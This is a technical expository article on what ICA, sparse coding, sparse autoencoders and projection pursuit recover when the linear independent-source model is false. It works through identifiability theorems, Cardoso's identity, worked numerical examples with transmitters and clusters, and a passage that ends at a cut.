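# What ICA and Sparse Coding Recover When the Linear Independent-Source Model Is False

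## The linear model and the ways it can be false

Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse coding are methods for breaking data into simpler parts when nobody knows in advance what the parts are. ICA looks for a linear change of coordinates that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, looks for a set of directions such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates any given data point. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, describes data that calls for ICA: an electrode on the scalp measures a weighted sum of the activity of many brain areas, a microphone measures several sounds at once, and the expression level of a gene may be the sum of many biological processes. Neuroscientists took up sparse coding in the 1990s as a model of how the brain processes images. More recently, researchers have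 applied it to the activations of language models, which are the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each piece of text.

Both methods assume that the data are a linear sum of hidden sources, which are either independent (ICA) or silent most of the time (sparse coding). If these assumptions and some further conditions hold, the best fit recovers the real sources, given enough data. But both methods also return an answer when the assumptions are false, and that answer has the same form.

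### Two sources and two sensors

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, starts from the cocktail party problem. Music and a voice fill a room, and two microphones record them. Sound adds linearly, so each microphone records a weighted sum of the two, with weights that depend on how near it stands to each. If $s$ is the vector of the two source signals at one moment and $x$ is the vector of the two recordings, then

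$$x = As,$$

where the mixing matrix $A$ holds the weights. Only $x$ is observable, and ICA has to work out both $A$ and $s$. Shlens compares this to finding $a$ and $b$ when all you have is their product. The assumption that the sources are independent is what rescues the problem.

To illustrate the procedure with small numbers, suppose the sources are two radio transmitters instead of the music and the voice. Each independently sends $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the two receivers record $x_1 = 2s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_1 + 2s_2$. The pair $(x_1, x_2)$ takes only four values: $(3,3)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-3,-3)$. Each recording has variance 5, and their covariance is 4.

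Most ICA algorithms begin with whitening, a linear rescaling after which all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. Here the sum $x_1 + x_2$ has variance 18, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ has variance 2, and the two are uncorrelated. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives

$$z_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Whitening has undone the unequal stretching, but it has recovered the sum and difference of the transmitters' signals, which are the original signals rotated by 45 degrees. The whitened data lie on the four points $(\pm\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt2)$, the corners of a diamond. Hyvärinen uses the same diamond, at a different size, to show that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, because whenever one coordinate is non-zero, the other must be zero.

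Whitening leaves a rotation undetermined for any invertible $A$. Every such matrix factors into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation, $A = U\Sigma V^\top$ (either rotation may include a reflection). If the sources are uncorrelated with variance one, the covariance of the data is $AA^\top = U\Sigma^2U^\top$, as Shlens shows. The covariance therefore determines $U$ and $\Sigma$ but contains no information about $V$. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) says that whitening "solves half of the problem of ICA", which is nearly exact as a count of unknowns. With 100 sources, $A$ has 10,000 unknowns, and whitening determines 5,050 of them and leaves 4,950 rotation angles.

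ICA uses independence to pick the angles. One measure of dependence is mutual information, the sum of the coordinates' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Each whitened coordinate in the example takes the values $\sqrt2$, $0$ and $-\sqrt2$ with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The four possible points are equally likely, so the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is $1.5 + 1.5 - 2 = 1$ bit. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate takes two equally likely values and has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information is then zero, and the coordinates are the two transmitters' signals.

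A rotation never changes the joint entropy, so only the separate coordinates matter. In practice an algorithm searches over sets of perpendicular unit vectors $w_i$ for the one that maximises

$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[G(w_i^\top z)\big].$$

In the maximum-likelihood version of ICA, the contrast function $G$ is the logarithm of the probability density the analyst expects a source to have. Hyvärinen notes that $G = -\log\cosh$ works well in many applications. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any variable with a given variance, so minimising mutual information means looking for uncorrelated directions that are as non-Gaussian as possible.

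### Comon's theorem

A source or a mixing matrix is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it up to order, sign and scale. These three ambiguities are built into the model. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) shows that doubling a source and halving its column of $A$ leaves the data unchanged, and so does reordering the sources together with their columns.

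In 1994 Pierre Comon established when $A$ can be identified up to the order and scale of its columns. Wang and Seigal (2024) state the exact condition in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. If the sources are independent, none of them is constant, and $A$ is square and invertible, then $A$ is identifiable in this sense if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

The proof for two sources is short and uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem from the early 1950s: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose that, after whitening, some rotation of the true sources also has independent coordinates. Unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, both sources appear in both coordinates, so both are Gaussian. If at most one source is Gaussian, the angle must therefore be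 a multiple of 90 degrees, and the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs.

ICA cannot separate two Gaussian sources. The joint density of independent Gaussians with equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so its contours are circles and no pair of axes fits better than any other, however much data is available. A single Gaussian source does no harm because this ambiguity requires at least two. Forré proves that $A$ also stays identifiable under added Gaussian noise if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent and no source contains an independent Gaussian part.

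Comon's theorem applies only to linear mixtures of independent sources and does not establish what ICA returns for any other data.

### More parts than dimensions

Comon's theorem also assumes that there are no more sources than sensors. Wang and Seigal explain that in the overcomplete case, where there are more sources than sensors, the mixing matrix may still be identifiable, but the sources are not recoverable because a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse to apply to the data.

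Sparse coding gets around the missing inverse by assuming that few sources are active at a time. Its learned directions are atoms, and together they form the columns of a dictionary $D$. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the standard objective. Apart from an offset term, it is

$$\min_{D,\,z}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\|x - Dz\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j |z_j|\Big],$$

where every atom has length one and, in many versions, no coefficient $z_j$ may be negative. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ that the analyst chooses. Without the fixed length there would be a cheap way out: make the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller, and the penalty shrinks for free.

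The penalty removes weak contributions and makes strong ones slightly too small. With a single atom and a data point at distance $c$ along it, the best coefficient is $c - \lambda$ when $c$ exceeds $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. If $\lambda = 0.5$, a distance of 3 gives a coefficient of 2.5 and a distance of 0.3 gives zero.

When there are more atoms than dimensions, the penalty also determines which of several exact descriptions of a point sparse coding uses. Take three atoms in the plane: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The point $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first two, with a penalty of $2$ (in units of $2\lambda$), or $\sqrt2$ times the diagonal, with a penalty of about $1.41$. Sparse coding uses the diagonal. If the first two atoms together actually generated the point, that description is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the reconstruction.

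Classical algorithms solve an optimisation problem for every data point, which is too slow for the millions or billions of words and word fragments that researchers feed through a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the optimisation with a trained network that has one hidden layer. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset, and then sets most of the results to zero by cutting off negative values or keeping only the $k$ largest. The decoder multiplies what remains by the dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder this simple may be unable to compute the best sparse code even when the dictionary is right. Dorrell therefore treats the objective above as the ideal that an SAE approximates, and argues that an SAE's output reflects the assumptions in that objective as well as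 the network under study.

Sparse coding has a counterpart to Comon's theorem. The true dictionary is unique, up to order and scale, if each data point uses few atoms, the atoms are not too similar, and the data show enough different combinations of them. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a version of this result in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assume that at most $k$ atoms are active at once and that no two different codes with at most $k$ active atoms produce the same data point. The second assumption means that every set of $2k$ atoms must be linearly independent. The three atoms in the plane meet this condition for $k = 1$ and fail it for $k = 2$.

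Similarity between atoms limits $k$. A bound in *Improved Sparsity Thresholds Through Dictionary Splitting* (2009) implies that if no two atoms have a cosine similarity above 0.1 in absolute value, any code with up to five active atoms is the sparsest one for its data point. The requirement for varied combinations is harder to meet. With 100 atoms and three active at a time, there are 161,700 possible combinations, and Hillar and Sommer's result for randomly drawn codes requires four samples of each, or about 650,000 in all. A dictionary for a language model has thousands of atoms, often with dozens active at a time, so no dataset will ever contain every combination.

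Later work relaxes these conditions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (2016) extends uniqueness to noisy data, with errors proportional to the noise. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow the alternative dictionary to be a different size, and prove that a smaller one that still describes the data exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many atoms for a single input. Even a fixed dictionary does not always determine the code. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary for which two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while using different atoms. Similarly, in overcomplete ICA, knowing the mixing does not determine the sources.

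### What a false model converges to

Misspecification means that the data do not come from the model the method assumes. In the standard statistical account, set out in Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a maximum-likelihood estimate still converges under mild conditions when the model is false. It converges to the member of the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The value a method converges to with unlimited data when its model is false is called the pseudo-true value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as "the actual target of the fitting procedure".

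Suppose an analyst fits an exponential distribution to numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The estimated rate is one over the sample mean, so it converges to 1. The estimate is stable and precise, but the fitted distribution implies that 13.5 percent of the numbers exceed 2, even though all of them are below 2.

The two transmitters show the same thing happening in ICA. Take the popular contrast $-\log\cosh$, which as a log-density describes a source that is usually near zero and occasionally large. The transmitters are never near zero, so the model is wrong about them, although the mixing is linear and the sources are perfectly independent. At the transmitters' own signals the objective $J$ equals $-0.868$. At their sum and difference it equals $-0.778$, which is higher, and no rotation scores better. The true sources in fact get the lowest score of any rotation. With unlimited data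 this version of ICA converges on the sum and the difference, every time, and collecting more data only makes it more certain. (Versions that estimate the shape of the source density from the data avoid this particular mistake.)

*Independent Component Analysis via Energy-based and Kernel-based Mutual Dependence Measures* (Jin and Matteson, 2018) proves this sort of convergence for a new algorithm, MDMICA, which whitens the data and then searches for the rotation that minimises a measure of dependence built from distances between data points. If a single rotation minimises the true dependence, the estimate converges to it whether or not the ICA model holds, and under some regularity conditions the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ samples. When the model is false, that rotation need not recover any source.

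Jin and Matteson also ran a small simulation of a misspecified case. They drew 1,000 samples of two variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and gave each algorithm $X_1$ and $X_2^2$. Squaring destroys the sign of $X_2$, so no linear method can recover $X_2$, and ICA can return at most $X_2^2$. On one of their measures, the dependence between the components was 0.548 thousandths before ICA. MDMICA reduced it to about 0.44, while the standard algorithms Infomax and JADE raised it to 0.606 and 1.031. FastICA, the most popular standard algorithm, ended slightly below or above the starting value depending on its settings. Jin and Matteson conclude that the usual algorithms can make components more dependent.

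The simulation is weak evidence for that conclusion, and a less reliable result than the convergence theorem. It is a single trial, and if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent draws, as the set-up implies, then $X_1$ and $X_2^2$ are independent too, so there was no real dependence to remove. With 1,000 samples, chance alone produces values of this measure up to roughly 0.001, and all the reported values are in that range. MDMICA may just have fitted the noise better.

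### Three ways for the model to fail

A wrong guess about the shape of the source distributions is a mild failure, because a more flexible contrast function corrects it. Three other failures are more serious because they violate the equation $x = As$ or the assumptions about $s$ that make it useful.

Sources may depend on one another. For example, two brain areas both become more active when a person wakes up, and a text that mentions dogs also mentions animals. Both examples violate independence. The second also lacks the variety of combinations that sparse coding needs, because the dog feature never appears without the animal feature.

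The mixing may be nonlinear. For example, a microphone that clips loud sounds does not record a weighted sum of the sources. The data then have the form $x = f(s)$ for some unknown nonlinear function $f$, which in general no matrix can undo.

Both methods treat a feature as a fixed direction with an intensity, but some features have no such direction and may instead vary along a curve. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which a cluster of atoms from an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 reconstructed the days of the week as a cycle. A set of values that lies along a curve or surface like this is called a feature manifold. Nelson and colleagues picture an SAE as covering such a surface with flat patches, in which case each atom belongs to a patch and no single atom is the feature.

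### Three senses of "canonical"

In each of these cases the method still has a pseudo-true value, and people will want to name it. Whether they should depends on whether the feature is canonical, meaning that the data or the network determines it, rather than the method, its settings or its random seed. People use "canonical" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

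One sense of identifiability is that the fit has a unique optimum. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call this statistical identifiability, meaning that every run that reaches the optimum gives the same representation, up to some simple transformation. It is a property of the method and the data together. Running the fit again is only a partial check because, as Hyvärinen warns, most ICA algorithms start from a random point and may stop at a local optimum, so runs can disagree even when the best answer is unique.

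Another sense is agreement across methods and settings. Leask and colleagues require canonical units to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They test this by comparing SAEs of different sizes, and find that the atoms do not line up as the requirement demands. Each dictionary size could have its own unique optimum, so uniqueness at one size does not guarantee agreement across sizes. Methods can also disagree on the same data. Given the four whitened points from the transmitters, ICA by mutual information returns the two transmitters, because they are independent. Sparse coding with two atoms returns the sum and the difference, because then each point needs only one atom. Both methods work as intended. The same four points would arise from two independent transmitters or from two signals that are never on at the same time, and we cannot tell which from the data alone.

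Most users want the components to correspond to something outside the fit, such as a transmitter, a brain area that a surgeon can locate, or a quantity that the network later uses. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call the ability to recover such a thing structural identifiability, and they need an extra assumption about how the data arose to prove it. Hyvärinen thinks what matters is whether the components "correspond to some real aspects of the data". He considers testing whether they came out independent not very relevant, because ICA often works well on sources that are far from independent.

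Repeatability is a minimum requirement, because a method that gives a different answer on every run cannot be right every time. But repeatability is only weak evidence that the answer is right. On the transmitter data, ICA with the $-\log\cosh$ contrast has a unique optimum and sparse coding agrees with it, yet both return the sum and difference of two signals that separate machines sent.

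## ICA as a search for non-Gaussian directions

ICA by mutual information and ICA with the fixed $-\log\cosh$ contrast give different results on the transmitter data, but both also run on data that contain no independent sources. We should therefore be able to describe what they optimize without mentioning sources. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* (Cardoso, 2003) does this for mutual information by splitting it into a part that depends on the correlations between the outputs and a part that depends on how far each output is from Gaussian.

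### Cardoso's identity

*Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry* (Cardoso, 2022) gives a short derivation. Let the outputs $y = Bx$ have mean zero and distribution $P$, where $B$ is any invertible matrix. We can simplify $P$ by treating the outputs as independent while keeping their marginal distributions, which gives $P_{\text{ind}}$, or by treating them as jointly Gaussian while keeping their covariance, which gives $P_{\text{gauss}}$. Doing both gives $P_{\text{both}}$, the distribution of independent Gaussians with the same variances as the outputs.

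Going from $P$ to $P_{\text{both}}$ by way of independence splits the log-ratio in two:

$$\log\frac{P}{P_{\text{both}}} = \log\frac{P}{P_{\text{ind}}} + \log\frac{P_{\text{ind}}}{P_{\text{both}}}.$$

Averaging over the data turns the first term on the right into the mutual information $I(y)$. The second term, a sum of functions of one output each, becomes $\sum_i N(y_i)$, where the non-Gaussianity $N(y_i)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of output $i$ from a Gaussian with the same variance.

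The other route goes through $P_{\text{gauss}}$. Its first step costs $N(y)$, the non-Gaussianity of all the outputs jointly. Its second step compares two Gaussians, so the log-ratio is quadratic in $y$ and its average depends only on the covariance. Call this average $C(y)$. It is zero exactly when the outputs are uncorrelated, and for two outputs with correlation $\rho$ it equals $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$. Both routes have the same total, so

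$$I(y) + \sum_i N(y_i) = C(y) + N(y).$$

An invertible matrix changes a distribution and its Gaussian approximation in the same way, so $N(y)$ is the same for every choice of $B$. This leaves

$$I(y) = C(y) - \sum_i N(y_i) + \text{constant}.$$

The derivation uses no sources and no mixing matrix. The identity holds for any data with a density and finite variances.

Two independent uniform sources with variance one provide a numerical check. Each has a non-Gaussianity of 0.176 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), for a total of 0.353. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each output a triangular distribution, which is much closer to Gaussian, so the total drops to 0.046. The mutual information between the outputs rises from zero to 0.307, which equals the drop in total non-Gaussianity.

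After whitening, $C(y)$ is zero for every rotation, so the rotation that minimises dependence is the one that maximises total non-Gaussianity. Cardoso describes whitening as putting an infinite weight on decorrelation, whereas mutual information weights decorrelation and non-Gaussianity equally. If the data are a mixture of independent sources, the extra weight only reduces statistical precision somewhat. If they are not, a search over all matrices may settle on slightly correlated outputs because their added non-Gaussianity outweighs their correlation. A search restricted to rotations of whitened data excludes those outputs, so whitening can change the answer when the model is false.

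The identity covers mutual information, but maximum likelihood with a fixed source density $q_i$ minimises something else. Cardoso shows that its target is

$$I(y) + \sum_i D\big[P_{y_i}\,\|\,q_i\big],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term rewards outputs for resembling the assumed density, whether or not they are independent. If the fit re-estimates the densities from the data for every candidate matrix, the second term vanishes and only mutual information remains.

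Independent sources are a stationary point of the likelihood whatever densities $q_i$ the analyst assumes. A point is stationary when $\psi_i(y_i)$ and $y_j$ have an average product of zero for every pair of different outputs, where $\psi_i$ is minus the slope of $\log q_i$. For independent outputs with mean zero, the average factorises and the factor $\mathbb{E}[y_j]$ is zero. But a stationary point may be a minimum or a maximum of the misfit, and Cardoso notes that the assumed density has to be "not too wrong" for the sources to be a minimum. For the transmitters, the density behind $-\log\cosh$ is wrong enough to make the sources a maximum among rotations, which explains the failure on their data.

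### Projection pursuit

Statisticians were searching for non-Gaussian directions before ICA was named. *What is Projection Pursuit?* (Jones and Sibson, 1987) traces the term "projection pursuit" to Friedman and Tukey (1974), who used it for a method of exploring data with many variables. The analyst chooses a score, called the projection index, and a computer looks for the line or plane on which the projected data score highest. If the index is variance, the result is principal component analysis (PCA). Huber (1985) and Jones and Sibson argued that a Gaussian projection is the least interesting kind, so a good index should measure distance from the Gaussian.

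With such an index, projection pursuit is the same procedure as ICA on whitened data. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) make this connection and note that projection pursuit assumes no data model. The most non-Gaussian directions are the independent components if the ICA model holds, and if it fails, "what we get are the projection pursuit directions".

One argument for treating non-Gaussian directions as interesting is that they are rare. Cui and Zhou (2019), in *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data*, cite a theorem of Diaconis and Freedman (1984), under which most projections of high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian. But a rare direction is not necessarily useful. Cui and Zhou compared PCA with projection pursuit, which used an entropy-based index approximated with log-cosh, on seven tables of gene activity in individual blood cells. They expected projection pursuit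 to separate the cell types better, but PCA kept cells of the same type closer together. They judged this by eye from scatter plots, and with hundreds or thousands of genes per table, some of the directions may be due to chance. Still, the index had no term for cell type, so the most non-Gaussian direction would not necessarily be the one a biologist wanted.

### A subspace without axes

Non-Gaussian component analysis asks how much of the ICA guarantee survives without independent sources. Blanchard, Kawanabe and colleagues (2005), in *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, assume only that the data are a signal confined to a few dimensions plus independent Gaussian noise. The signal can have any shape, and the noise can be as large as the signal, so PCA need not find it. The density then has the form

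$$p(x) = g(Tx)\,\varphi_\Gamma(x),$$

where $T$ is a matrix that maps the data to a few dimensions, $\varphi_\Gamma$ is a Gaussian density with covariance $\Gamma$, and $g$ is an unknown function.

Many combinations of $g$, $T$ and $\Gamma$ give the same density, so none of the three is identifiable. The data do determine the set of directions that $T$ sends to zero, which contain only noise. The directions perpendicular to them form the non-Gaussian subspace. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Log-Density Gradient Estimation* (2016) credits Theis and Kawanabe (2006) with the identifiability result.

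Blanchard and colleagues find the subspace with a formula that works for almost any smooth function $h$. On whitened data, the vector

$$\beta(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[x\,h(x) - \nabla h(x)\big]$$

always lies in the non-Gaussian subspace. To see why, take a noise direction $u$. For a standard Gaussian coordinate that is independent of the rest, the average of $(u^\top x)\,h(x)$ equals the average slope of $h$ along $u$. The two terms of $\beta(h)$ therefore cancel in every noise direction, and whatever is left must point into the signal. Their algorithm computes $\beta(h)$ for many functions and takes the main directions of the resulting vectors.

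If $h(x) = f(w^\top x)$ for some direction $w$, computing $\beta(h)$ is the same as one step of FastICA. So with unlimited data and any smooth contrast, every FastICA step with a non-zero result lands in the non-Gaussian subspace. The contrast only affects where in the subspace the step lands.

This argument does not determine axes inside the subspace, because $g$ can be any function, including one with no preferred directions. In ICA, the axes come from the independence of the sources. Even Forré's result for data with Gaussian noise requires the non-Gaussian sources to be independent of one another. Without this assumption, the result guarantees recovery of only a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace, rather than individual directions.

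With finite data, even this weaker guarantee requires every direction in the subspace to be far enough from Gaussian to be distinguished from noise. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis using Entropy Methods* (2018) points out that an algorithm can't recover the whole subspace if the only assumption is that one direction in it is far from Gaussian.

### Two clusters

In clustered data, a non-Gaussian direction can be one that separates the clusters, even when no separate source signals exist. Suppose the data come from two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The best direction for separating the clusters is the linear discriminant, $\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_2-\mu_1)$. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) credits Peña and Prieto (2001) with the result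 that this direction can be found using kurtosis, without any cluster labels.

After whitening, the two cluster means lie on one axis, and the components of the data perpendicular to it are Gaussian and independent of the component along it. Excess kurtosis is the fourth moment of a standardised variable minus 3. For a weighted sum of independent variables with unit variance, where the squared weights add to one, it is the sum of the variables' excess kurtoses, each multiplied by the fourth power of its weight. Gaussian variables have zero excess kurtosis, so a projection at an angle $\phi$ to the axis has excess kurtosis $\kappa\cos^4\phi$, where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis along the axis. The axis therefore maximises kurtosis if $\kappa$ is positive and minimises it if $\kappa$ is negative.

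The sign depends on the sizes of the clusters. Let $p$ be the smaller cluster's share of the points, let $q = p(1-p)$, and let $d$ be the distance between the means in within-cluster standard deviations along the discriminant. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{q(1-6q)\,d^4}{(1+q\,d^2)^2}.$$

This is zero when $q = 1/6$, which means a share of $p = (3-\sqrt3)/6$, or about 21.1 percent. A much smaller cluster looks like a group of outliers and gives a long tail, which makes the kurtosis positive. Clusters of similar size give two humps and a negative kurtosis. Skewness, the third moment of the standardised variable, behaves differently. For clusters four standard deviations apart, the values along the discriminant are:

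| Smaller cluster's share | Excess kurtosis | Skewness (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.81 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 1.78 | 1.21 |
| 21.1% | 0 | 0.88 |
| 35% | −0.99 | 0.44 |
| 50% | −1.28 | 0 |

At 21.1 percent, every projection has the same kurtosis as a Gaussian, although the clusters barely overlap. Moving them further apart does not change this, because $d$ does not affect the sign of the excess kurtosis.

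Radojičić and colleagues maximise the square of the excess kurtosis, because the choice between maximising and minimising kurtosis depends on cluster sizes that an analyst rarely knows in advance. The method still fails at the cluster share where excess kurtosis is zero, and its estimates are poor at nearby shares. In their limit of very distant clusters, it is as efficient as discriminant analysis with the labels when the two clusters are equal in size. Their formula implies that it needs about 5.5 times as many samples as discriminant analysis for the same precision when the smaller cluster holds 30 percent of the data, and about 28 times as many when it holds 25 percent.

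Skewness works at 21.1 percent but fails when the clusters are equal, because the distribution is then symmetric. The usual remedy is to combine skewness with kurtosis. In *Joint Use of Third and Fourth Cumulants in Independent Component Analysis*, Virta, Nordhausen and Oja (2015) study a weighted sum of squared skewness and squared excess kurtosis, and single out weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which reproduce a standard test for normality. *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (2016) finds that these weights are close to the best choice for a wide range of cluster sizes and distances. A classical approximation to $N(y_i)$ uses the same four-to-one ratio, so the combined index is a rough proxy for the non-Gaussianity in Cardoso's identity.

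The combined index is only a proxy for the true non-Gaussianity $N(y_i)$, however. Suppose the data form three equally spaced clusters on a line, with two thirds of the points in the middle cluster and a sixth in each of the others. The skewness is zero by symmetry and the excess kurtosis is also zero, so the index is zero even though the clusters are easy to see in a histogram. $N(y_i)$ is zero only for a Gaussian, but it is harder to estimate from data.

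Radojičić and colleagues also prove that the two-cluster mixture satisfies the ICA model, with position along the discriminant as the only non-Gaussian source. The discriminant is therefore the correct direction for ICA to return. But this "source" is a cluster label blurred by noise, not a signal that a separate process emits and the sensors mix with others.

### Three clusters

With three clusters the ICA model generally fails. Suppose the data consist of three equally likely points that are not on one line, such as three kinds of object with negligible variation within each kind. An invertible matrix and a shift can turn any triangle into any other. *Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher discriminant subspace* (Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to prove that, for a broad family of methods, how strongly the directions of such clusters stand out depends only on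 each cluster's share of the data, not on the clusters' positions. For three equal clusters, whitening always produces an equilateral triangle with corners $\sqrt2$ from the centre.

Project the corners onto a direction at an angle $\theta$ to one of them. The three values are $\sqrt2\cos\theta$, $\sqrt2\cos(\theta-120°)$ and $\sqrt2\cos(\theta-240°)$. Their average square is 1, as whitening requires. Their average fourth power is

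$$\frac{4}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\cos^4(\theta - 120°k) = \frac43\cdot\frac98 = 1.5,$$

because the parts that vary with $\theta$ cancel over the three corners. The excess kurtosis is therefore $-1.5$ in every direction. This is a long way from the Gaussian value of zero, so kurtosis easily distinguishes the plane of the triangle from surrounding noise. Within the plane it has no preference at all.

The average third power does vary with direction. It equals $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cos3\theta$, or about $0.707\cos3\theta$, so squared skewness is largest when the direction points towards a corner or directly away from one. A search that finds one direction at a time (deflation) therefore has three equally good first directions, 120 degrees apart, each separating one cluster from the other two. The second direction must be perpendicular to the first, so it separates the two remaining clusters. An analyst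 might read the pair as "A or not A" and "B or C", but another run could just as well give "B or not B" and "A or C".

ICA can also search for all the directions jointly. Turning a direction by 90 degrees changes $\cos^2 3\theta$ into $\sin^2 3\theta$, so the total squared skewness of any perpendicular pair is

$$\tfrac12\cos^23\theta + \tfrac12\sin^23\theta = \tfrac12.$$

The joint score is again constant across rotations, even though it uses the same index on the same data. Adding squared excess kurtosis does not help, because that is constant too. The total log-cosh score varies with the rotation, but by less than 0.0001, far too little to detect in an ordinary sample. A real sample never has exactly equal shares, so an algorithm will still stop at some rotation, but which one will depend on sampling noise or the starting point.

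Minimising mutual information, even jointly, finds the same three rotations as deflation with skewness, but all of them leave substantial dependence between the outputs. The joint entropy of the three points is $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits, under every rotation. Under most rotations, the corners have three different projections on each axis, so each coordinate also has an entropy of 1.585 bits, and the mutual information is 1.585 bits. If one axis points at a corner, the other two corners project to the same value on that axis, and both the entropy of that coordinate and the mutual information fall to 0.918 bits. This is the minimum, and three rotations reach it.

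Becquart and colleagues study a different use of fourth moments, known in ICA as fourth-order blind identification (FOBI). FOBI whitens the data, computes a second covariance matrix that gives more weight to points far from the mean, and takes that matrix's eigenvectors as the components. The matrix is scaled so that every pure noise direction has an eigenvalue of 1. For the equilateral triangle in ten dimensions, the two directions in the triangle's plane both have an eigenvalue of 0.83. FOBI can therefore distinguish the plane from the noise, but it cannot determine axes within the plane because the two eigenvalues are equal.

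Unequal cluster sizes break the tie between eigenvalues, but they can also make FOBI miss a direction that separates clusters. In the numerical work of Becquart and colleagues, an eigenvalue crosses 1 when one of three clusters shrinks to roughly 18 percent of the data, compared with 21 percent for two clusters. At shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent, the direction that separates the two smaller clusters has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so FOBI can't distinguish it from noise. Its excess kurtosis is $-0.5$, however, so a direct search on squared kurtosis could detect it, even though both methods use fourth moments.

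Adding more directions may not uncover every cluster either. Franceschini and Loperfido's *Some remarks on kurtosis projection pursuit for clustering* reports that heuristic arguments and limited evidence suggest kurtosis usually detects only two clusters when there are more. This tendency has exceptions. The paper derives conditions under which kurtosis does better, and describes a real dataset with more than two clusters on which minimising kurtosis worked. Still, a component with two humps is poor evidence that the data contain only two groups.

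### When contrasts agree

The choice of contrast matters much less when the model is true. Virta and colleagues explain that under the conditions of Comon's theorem, all valid ICA methods converge to the same components. A method is valid if it recovers the sources whenever the model holds and the method's own conditions are met. Methods based on kurtosis require that at most one source have zero excess kurtosis, and those based on skewness require that at most one have zero skewness.

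The agreement comes from how moments combine. If $u$ is a unit vector and the sources $s_k$ are independent with variance one, the excess kurtosis of $u^\top s$ is $\sum_k u_k^4\kappa_k$, where $\kappa_k$ is the excess kurtosis of $s_k$. The squares $u_k^2$ sum to one, so the fourth powers sum to less than one unless $u$ picks out a single source. A mixture of sources therefore has a smaller absolute excess kurtosis than the source with the largest. Virta and colleagues prove the same kind of inequality for any weighted sum of squared skewness and squared kurtosis, so the weights affect the precision of the estimate but not its target.

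The triangle has no independent coordinates, so the argument does not apply and the different scores have no common set of directions to find. Kurtosis is the same in every direction, while a search using skewness singles out three directions or none, depending on how it proceeds. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because these results already assume unlimited data. The directions ICA finds therefore depend partly on the choice of contrast, which is also at issue in a dispute over whether ICA of brain scans finds independent sources or merely sparse ones.

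This suggests running ICA with several contrasts. If two of them give clearly different components on a large dataset, either the model is false or at least one contrast is being used outside the conditions under which it works. Agreement between contrasts is weaker evidence about the model. For example, on two well-separated clusters with shares of 10 and 90 percent, skewness, kurtosis and mutual information all find the discriminant, whether the clusters are two species of flower or two settings of a faulty sensor.

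## Non-Gaussian directions found in noise

So far, we have assumed unlimited data for the search for non-Gaussian directions that Cardoso's identity describes. In a finite dataset with many dimensions, some directions look non-Gaussian by chance, and an algorithm that maximises non-Gaussianity will find them. Below, $n$ is the number of data points and $p$ is the number of dimensions.

### Most projections look Gaussian

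The argument that non-Gaussian projections are interesting because they are rare rests on the Diaconis–Freedman theorem. *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) states the theorem for a fixed collection of points, with no assumption about where they came from. If nearly all the points have about the same length and nearly all pairs are close to orthogonal, then the histogram of the points along a random direction approaches a Gaussian as $n$ and $p$ grow.

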